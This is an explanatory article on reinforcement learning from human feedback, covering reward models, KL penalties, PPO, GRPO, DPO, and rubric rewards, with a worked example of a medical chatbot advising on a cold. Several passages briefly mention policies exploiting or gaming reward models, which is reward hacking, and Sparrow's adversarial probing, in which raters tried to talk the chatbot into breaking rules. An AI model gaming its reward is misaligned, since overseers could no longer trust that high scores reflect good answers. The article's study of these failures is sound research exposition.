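# Reinforcement learning with a human in the loop: training models to meet domain standards, and how it fails

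## What does it mean to train a model with a human in the loop?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People judge samples of the output, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce output that the second scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now use it, and several methods derived from it, to bring language models up to the standards of particular fields, such as medicine, mental health care, teaching and news reporting.

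Suppose a 35-year-old man with a cough, a runny nose, mild muscle aches and a temperature under 100°F asks a chatbot what to do. One answer recommends rest, fluids and steam inhalation, with paracetamol if the fever rises. Another recommends the same rest, fluids and steam, plus five days of antibiotics. A clinician asked which answer meets professional standards can easily choose the first, because antibiotics treat bacterial infections and do nothing for a common cold.

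Patients may choose differently. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, scripted both answers with the help of two practising physicians, along with similar pairs about childhood diarrhoea and tension headache. They showed the pairs to 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore and asked whose advice each person would accept. Across the three illnesses, a majority chose the chatbot that overprescribed. Doctors in India often do give antibiotics for viral infections, so the worse answer looked like ordinary care. Had a model been trained on these choices, it would have learned to offer antibiotics for colds.

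The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. A *reward* is a number given to an answer, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce answers with high rewards. A *rater* is anyone who judges the model's answers for training or testing, whether a contractor, a professional or a user. Since raters cannot read every answer the policy produces during training, developers train a *reward model* on the raters' judgements to score answers in their place. A *domain standard* is what a field's practitioners require of a good answer. Some of it is written down, as in a clinical guideline, and some is tacit, like a nurse's sense of when reassurance becomes dismissive.

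### Standards, preferences and checkable facts

A rater can be wrong about a domain standard, because it belongs to a profession, but nobody else can correct a rater's own preference. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how far the two diverge. Three physicians judged 7,034 pairs of answers to real health questions. Each pair already had a label for the better answer, which mostly reflected the judgement of ordinary users. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. They agreed with the earlier labels only 60% to 64% of the time. The professional view therefore differs from the lay one, but only modestly, and the physicians often disagreed with each other.

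Even a clinician's preference for an answer differs from the same clinician's judgment of whether it is safe. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied votes in which clinicians picked the better of two answers and also scored each answer separately from −2 to +2. In 46% of about 5,200 votes, the chosen answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, and the chosen answer scored lower in only 4% of votes. In a tie, something other than harmlessness decided the vote, and the vote alone does not show what it was. A comparison also only ranks two answers, so the preferred one may still fall below the required standard.

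Facts that a program can check need no human rater. Software can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. Even then, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, checking the outcome does not settle what to reward or by how much, because a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. Domain standards usually contain a few checkable facts. A program could compare a drug dose with a reference table, or a quotation in a news story with the transcript. Much of the rest is hard for a program to check. Under one of the principles that Lyu and colleagues drew up with physicians, a model should use "calm, non-alarmist language" to convey that a condition may be serious, and no simple program can tell whether a paragraph does that.

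### What the human does

"Human in the loop" is a loose phrase. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of 134 studies, apply it to any design in which human input has a practical effect on how people develop, deploy, supervise or govern an AI system. RLHF is one training method under that heading. They also separate a human *in* the loop, without whom the system cannot act, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors it and may step in. Faced with the question about the cold, a person could do any of the following:

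- demonstrate, by writing the answer the model should have given;
- compare, by picking the better of two answers or ranking several;
- score, by giving one answer a mark, overall or against a list of criteria;
- correct, by editing an answer or explaining what is wrong with it;
- approve, by reading an answer before the patient does and releasing or blocking it.

The subject here is human judgement used for training, which can take the form of demonstrations, comparisons, scores or corrections. Approval, by contrast, normally happens when the model is used. A clinician who blocks the antibiotics answer at that point protects one patient but doesn't change the model. Marking the same answer down during training changes the model's policy, and so the answers that later patients get, but the clinician will never see those answers. A chatbot trained on thousands of clinicians' verdicts may therefore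 talk to patients without a clinician in the loop, as a hospital manager would use the phrase.

### Why learn a reward from people?

Reinforcement learning needs a number that rates each attempt. In games, this can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks that have no such score, such as a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a measure of how well it has cooked the egg. An approximate formula is risky because training will often find behaviour that rates highly under the formula but isn't what the person wanted.

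One option is to demonstrate the task, but this fails when people cannot perform it themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and an inhuman shape. People can often still recognise the behaviour they want, but scoring every attempt would take them far too long, since such systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used the model to score the rest.

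Health answers pose the same problem, because no formula can score the medical quality of a paragraph of advice. But good professional answers are harder to recognise. The 2017 raters were contractors working from a description of one or two sentences, and anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip. Most of the Bangalore participants accepted the wrong treatment. Recognising a good answer in a professional field is part of the expertise, so the argument for learning a reward from people holds only if they have that expertise or good instructions.

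A simpler alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that fine-tuning adjusts the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word), so that its text comes to resemble the examples, while RLHF works on whole answers. RLHF gives the model information about which answers are better and which to avoid, without prescribing any particular one. An example answer to the man with the cold would not recommend antibiotics, but it also would not show the model that recommending them is a mistake. In RLHF, when the policy proposes antibiotics and earns a low reward, training makes that answer less likely.

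Some evidence from medicine suggests that the difference matters. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues used HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria for each. They fine-tuned a small model on 9,000 example answers to 3,000 of the questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the 2,000 questions kept out of training fluctuated without lasting improvement. When they instead trained the same model by reinforcement learning on other health questions, with rewards based on physician-revised criteria, its overall HealthBench score rose from 40.6% to 51.0%. The comparison is only suggestive because the two runs used different questions. The pilot also provides little evidence about fine-tuning on clinicians' answers, since another language model wrote the examples.

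### From backflips to InstructGPT

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings before 2017, mostly in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots. Their raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot the backflip. The agent could learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, a problem the method still has, but collecting comparisons throughout training instead of all at the start kept it from doing so.

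The following year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used demonstrations from what it called a "human in the loop" at the outset, then comparisons as the agent trained. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treated preference as a type of guidance in its own right, suited to tasks that people find hard to demonstrate or to evaluate step by step. By then, researchers were also moving the method from games to text, starting with narrow tasks such as summarising.

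The work that set the pattern for chatbots was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
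3. The policy answered a further set of about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, and reinforcement learning raised its reward while a penalty kept it from moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only gone through the first step of training. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the result was not limited to the people whose data trained the model.

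Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The ratings also depended on the instructions raters were given. The team prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward built from the judgement of 40 screened contractors may be adequate for a general-purpose assistant, but developers of a medical assistant need a reason to think that those contractors' judgement reflects medical standards.

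### Human judgement in training in 2026

*Post-training* is the work of improving a model after its initial training on text. In early 2023, much of the interest in post-training was in RLHF. Lambert now describes RLHF as one of three parts of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and basic skills. Preference training, which includes RLHF, shapes style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the result.

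The balance among them has shifted quickly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of training with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems and added preference reward models in the last stage, alongside more checkable problems. For several 2026 models, Lambert reports, developers trained a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merged their skills into one final model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra drew on more than ten specialists.

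Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step into a major part of model training. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 at about 5% of the computing time of its initial training. For Beam, released in October 2026, the figure is more than 170%. These totals do not show how much of the training relied on human judgement, but Lambert says most of the new work is in verifiable rewards and reasoning. That still leaves people more than tone to judge, since decisions such as whether to send a worried caller to an emergency department are also hard to quantify.

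*JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for answers that software cannot check. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, which a *judge model* (a language model that marks answers in place of a person) applies to each answer. Preference reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Rubrics work for open-ended answers and are easy to inspect, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. How preferences and rubrics compare in expert fields is still poorly tested, because researchers have seldom had the same experts supply both kinds of judgement on the same tasks.

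Developers also combine these sources, which changes what the human does. For their rubric-based training, Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians for 632 hours of work, at a total cost of about $15,000. The physicians judged pairs of answers and revised criteria that a language model had drafted from those judgements. They contributed to the reward only before reinforcement learning began. During the training, a judge model marked the policy's answers.

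## How do human judgements change what the model writes?

In RLHF a rater's verdict reaches the policy indirectly, through the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, laid out the loop for text, and most later work keeps its shape:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Raters pick the best answer, or rank them all.
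3. Developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The changed policy writes new answers, raters compare those, and the cycle starts again.

In a simplified version of the earlier example, the policy has only two possible answers for the man with the cold. Answer A recommends rest and fluids and lists the symptoms that should send him to a doctor. Answer B gives the same advice without the list. The starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, and clinicians who see both answers prefer A about 69% of the time. These figures are invented, but real training uses the same arithmetic.

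### From choices to a score

Developers mostly ask raters to compare outputs because people find it hard to score each one on its own. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

Turning choices into a score takes an assumption about how a choice depends on quality. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

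P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the scores gives 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives 69%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

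Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. Developers take a copy of the language model, replace the last layer (which normally predicts the next token) with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until its numbers predict the raters' choices. The *loss*, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is for each comparison:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

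If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the loss is 0.37 when a rater chooses A and 1.17 when a rater chooses B. Each choice of A widens the gap between the scores, and each choice of B narrows it by more than twice as much, because the model had given B only a 31% chance of being chosen. If 69 clinicians in 100 choose A, these changes cancel out at a gap of 0.8.

If all 100 raters choose A, the loss doesn't limit how far apart the two options' scores can grow. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This assumption caps any predicted preference at 95%.

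In practice, a reward model is trained on many thousands of pairs with only a few judgements on each, rarely a hundred, and has to generalise from them. Raters can provide more comparisons in the same time by ranking several answers to a prompt. A contractor who ranked nine InstructGPT answers supplied 36 pairs after reading the prompt once. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling those pairs in among all the others made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fit its training comparisons at the expense of new ones, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

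Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice, so the scores have no natural zero. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.4. Developers set the zero by convention; Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of answers written by their contractors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training and on its effect on the policy, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A reward of 1.2, like the comparisons behind it, does not show that an answer is good enough to give a patient.

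### Reward minus a penalty

A policy that simply chased the reward would write the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers don't want that, partly because the reward model is only reliable on answers resembling those that raters judged, and partly because a policy with one answer to everything has lost its variety. So they train for reward minus a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

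The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the average, over answers that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

This objective has a known best solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training:

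new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide the probability of one answer by that of the other, so we can work with the odds. The starting odds of A to B are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. At β = 0.5, the reward gap of 0.8 multiplies them by exp(0.8/0.5), about 4.95, giving odds of 1.24, or a 55% chance of writing A. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and the policy writes A 99.9% of the time.

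| | Chance of writing A | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 36% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 55% | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The best policy at β = 0.5 still leaves out the warning symptoms almost half the time because the KL penalty on a policy that always wrote A would outweigh the extra reward. Such a policy would have a KL divergence of 1.61, so a penalty of 0.80 would be subtracted from its reward of 1.2. That leaves 0.40, less than the untrained model's 0.56.

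The share of answers that include the list also need not match the share of clinicians who wanted it. If 69% of clinicians prefer the list, it can appear in 36%, 55% or 99.9% of answers, depending on the value of β that the developer picks. At a low β, the model almost always does what a modest majority of raters preferred.

The formula also multiplies the *old* probability. An answer that the starting model never writes has a probability of zero, and no reward can raise it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source." If the starting model never listed warning symptoms, clinicians would never see such a list and could not prefer it. Demonstrations have to teach the model the behaviour first, which is a good part of why supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning.

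Real training runs usually stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by replacing the human rater with a program that rated the sentiment of a text, so that they knew the reward exactly. After two million sampled continuations, their policy fell well short of the best achievable reward for its KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. As the policy moved further, its reward rose but its text became less natural. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it cannot guarantee that answers keep improving as the reward rises.

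### What PPO and GRPO do

The optimum is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so developers can't compute Z and have to approach the optimum by trial. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in better-than-expected answers more likely and those in worse-than-expected answers less likely. An answer's *advantage* is how much better it scores than expected. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and keep the updates stable.

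Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games to get more out of each batch of samples. Updating a policy several times on the same batch does this, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO therefore compares each action's current probability with its probability when the batch was collected, and gives no credit for change beyond a narrow band, typically 20% either way. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.20, PPO gives no credit for raising it past 0.24 on that batch.

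Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with a 20% clipping band and −0.39 with no limit on policy updates. In RLHF, clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty, weighted by β, controls how far it ends up from the starting model.

PPO trains a *value model* to predict, at each token, what reward the finished answer will get. For language models, this takes a lot of computing resources. Lambert counts four models that PPO needs: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, and the value model, which is itself another large language model. The prediction is also difficult because the reward normally arrives only when the answer is complete.

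*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

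Suppose the policy gives the man with the cold answer A once and answer B four times. The average reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so A gets an advantage of +2 and each B gets −0.5. Every token of A becomes more likely, including the tokens about rest and fluids that it shares with B, because the algorithm has no way to identify which part of the answer earned the reward. Over many samples, the shared tokens gain and lose about equally, so the net effect is on the list of symptoms.

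If all five answers had been B, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. To avoid such prompts, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe that Amazon researchers published in full, drops those that the policy already solves and, in most stages, those that it never solves.

With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on school-level word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they are evidence that the training as a whole helped, but they don't show that GRPO beats PPO. GRPO's clear advantage over PPO is that it needs less computing power.

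### Sampling again

Once the policy has changed, it writes answers unlike those the raters judged, so the reward model must extrapolate. Collecting comparisons on the new answers addresses this. Ziegler and colleagues tested the approach by training two summarising models on 60,000 human labels each. Raters compared only the starting model's summaries for the first model, but compared new summaries throughout training for the second. Raters preferred the second model's summaries on about two-thirds of the texts. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, fresh comparisons made no difference, and 5,000 in total were enough. Ziegler and colleagues caution that results varied a good deal between runs.

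They also found the continuous version hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time they identified a careless rater, they had already trained the reward model on that rater's labels. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting more comparisons.

Human judgements are now normally collected in batches. Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly deliveries for about six weeks, with the buyer hoping for a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 such stages. InstructGPT only partly relied on judgements of its updated models, since most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

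When training runs in several rounds, developers must choose which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. *DeepSeekMath* describes a repeated version of GRPO in which developers retrain the reward model on the new policy's answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and then make the current policy the new reference. The penalty therefore measures only how far the policy has moved since the last round, and no term in the objective measures its total distance from the original model.

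### Dropping the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches the same objective without fitting a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

reward of an answer = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, which removes the quantity nobody could compute.

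The running example shows that this works. At β = 0.5 the best policy raised A from 20% to 55.3% and cut B from 80% to 44.7%. The implied reward is 0.5 × log(0.553/0.2) = 0.51 for A and 0.5 × log(0.447/0.8) = −0.29 for B. The difference is 0.80, the same as between the original rewards. Any policy therefore implies a set of reward gaps, and a developer can put those gaps into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict the raters' choices. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the implied rewards had the order wrong.

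Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run. DPO is attractive when raters such as clinicians are scarce, because it needs only a fixed set of their comparisons.

The drawback is that basic DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas PPO and GRPO score whatever the policy currently writes, including mistakes it has just started making. DPO works best when the pairs come from the starting model. When they don't, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune that model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. DPO also inherits the weaknesses of the comparisons, since it makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

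### The early evidence

The first large demonstrations on text were in summarising. Ziegler and colleagues' models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which the raters liked but the researchers did not. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same method with larger models and supervised the raters far more closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the post author's own.

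Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the authors' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, raters gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the model trained on feedback, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the authors.

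The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model had also learned something about content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it read well but was false, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

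The Reddit-trained model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, so what it learned from the raters carried over to a field they had not judged. This is encouraging for training models to meet professional standards, but a faithful summary is much the same thing on Reddit and in a newspaper. Transfer between, say, general health advice and psychotherapy would be a harder test.

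The test against imitation was also less even than it looks. Collecting the human comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work, while the imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had typed under their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations. Part of the gain may have come from better human work rather than from using comparisons.

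InstructGPT extended the result from one task to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred its smallest model to the full-size GPT-3, and that at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A fair part of that gap arose because GPT-3 had learned only to continue text and often did not treat an instruction as something to carry out. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

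The training also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text from its original training. A developer who tunes a model towards one field's standards risks similar drops in other areas, and will miss them if all the tests come from that field.

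### What has replaced these recipes

Few developers would now build InstructGPT the way OpenAI did. PPO has lost ground to GRPO and to simpler methods that also work without a value model. The bigger change is the shift to checkable rewards, which *PaperGym* (2026) calls "the dominant post-training paradigm for reasoning". DeepSeek trained its first R1 model, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the history of that project, quotes the developers as saying they avoided a learned reward model because it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training.

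Many of these runs also omit the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes this as common practice and found that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. This makes sense for checkable tasks, because a program that compares an answer with the known solution stays accurate however far the policy has moved. A reward model fitted to clinicians' choices does not, so the finding is a poor reason to drop the penalty when training on human judgement.

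Preference training now has a smaller role. *What Broke & Why* argues that it shapes correctness poorly, and developers working on reasoning or agents often skip it. Chang and colleagues keep it as the last of eight stages, after training on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of tool use. They put it last to minimize the time the policy spends training on its reward, which they consider the easiest to game.

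On Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, the stage still raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative writing win rate remained below the 60.3% achieved by the version that the base model's developer had released. The whole recipe used public data and no new human annotation.

Many teams now train models without collecting new human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to gather. Newcomers often use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. The people whose judgement shaped a model may therefore have judged a different model's answers, for another purpose, some years earlier. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

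*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merged more than ten expert models by *on-policy distillation*. A single student model writes its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between its token probabilities and those of the relevant expert. The divergence is the training objective here, whereas in RLHF it is a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Human judgements that went into training one of the experts would reach the final model indirectly, through that expert's probabilities.

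PPO and GRPO run the same way whatever produces the reward. A judge model's score, based on a clinician's rubric, can replace the Bradley-Terry score without changing how the advantages are calculated or how β is applied. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a rubric score can have a meaning of its own, such as the share of required points an answer covers.

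## How is a professional standard turned into a reward?

If clinicians prefer answers that mention warning symptoms, a reward model trained on their overall preferences learns to score such answers higher. But the model contains no list of requirements, so nobody can inspect it to find the requirement behind a score or see which requirements are missing. To train a model to meet a specific standard, developers have to write the standard down and base rewards on it. They have done this with separate rules, weighted rubrics, and long guides to good and bad behaviour.

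### Separate rules

An early example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke three broad aims (that the chatbot be helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. One rule forbids threatening statements. Another is "Do not offer financial advice", with a note that general questions about investment are fine.

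The untrained chatbot rarely wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it, so the researchers had few examples of harm to work from. They based the rules about harm on published research into abusive and discriminatory language, and consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice.

Raters then picked the best of several possible replies. They also did *adversarial probing*, in which each rater received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. Using separate rules made judgments easier, since raters can tell whether a chatbot claimed to have feelings more easily than whether a conversation was "harmful". It also let the researchers collect more data on whichever rules needed it.

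They trained preference reward models on the choices and a separate *rule reward model* on the verdicts. The rule model reads a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. Reinforcement learning then used both:

reward = preference score + average score for following the rules

The researchers rescaled the two scores before adding them, and also included automatic checks that replies were valid and concise.

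When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much more often, but it also broke more rules. They trained the final system on both the preference score and the rule score. For each message, it wrote eight candidate replies and showed the one the reward models scored highest. Raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, in a test covering 18 of the 23 rules.

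Despite that average, training brought no improvement on the rules closest to professional practice, which forbid giving medical or legal advice and using stereotypes, insults or microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Web searches often turned up convincing support for a medical answer. The team had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

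Sparrow is no longer current, but its limits explain what came next. Its rule against giving medical advice provided no way to judge which medical advice is good. The rules were also the same for every conversation, whereas a clinician's duties depend on the patient. Because the rule score was a plain average, offering medical advice counted no more heavily than claiming to have opinions. Glaese and colleagues described the rules as a way to test their method and warned that the rules would need to be expanded substantially before real use.

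### Weighted rubrics

With a rubric, a developer can set different requirements for each question and give the important ones more weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics at the data company Scale AI as the reward for GRPO. In the simplest version, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets:

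reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Faults need some care. Gunjal and colleagues word them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. A short rubric for the man with the cold might be:

- +5: identifies a viral cold as the likely cause
- +3: lists the symptoms that should send him to a doctor
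- +2: recommends rest and fluids
- −4: recommends antibiotics

Suppose an answer identifies the cold, recommends rest and fluids, and doesn't recommend antibiotics, but omits the warning symptoms. It earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of the 14 available points, a reward of 0.79.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score differently. It subtracts points for each fault in an answer and divides by the positive points alone, so the same answer scores 7/10.

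| What the answer contains | Points for avoiding faults | Points off for committing them |
|---|---|---|
| Viral cold, warning symptoms, rest and fluids | 14/14 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Viral cold, rest and fluids | 11/14 = 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Viral cold, warning symptoms, rest and fluids, antibiotics | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Viral cold only | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Nothing relevant | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0/10 = 0.00 |

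The choice makes no difference for GRPO. On any one question, each score in the middle column is a fixed multiple of the score to its right, plus a constant. GRPO removes both the multiple and the constant when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The choice does affect published scores, so a 0.7 from one team may not mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

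The third and fourth rows show a more serious problem. An answer that recommends unnecessary antibiotics outscores one that correctly identifies a cold and stops there, because the list of symptoms and the advice about rest make up for the fault. Raising the fault's weight above 5 would reverse the order of those two answers, but in a longer rubric other minor points could again outweigh it. Many professional requirements don't allow this kind of compensation, and a doctor can't make up for a dangerous prescription by being thorough elsewhere.

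One remedy is to multiply scores instead of adding them. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment firm Vanguard to rewrite users' questions as search queries. They multiply the part of the reward for finding the right passages by a factor that falls as low as 0.4 when the query loses the content of the original question. A query that finds good passages for the wrong question therefore loses up to 60% of that part of the reward.

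### Do rubrics produce better answers?

Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Physicians had not written rubrics on nearly that scale, so a language model drafted one for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote 16 answers to each question, and a small judge model marked them.

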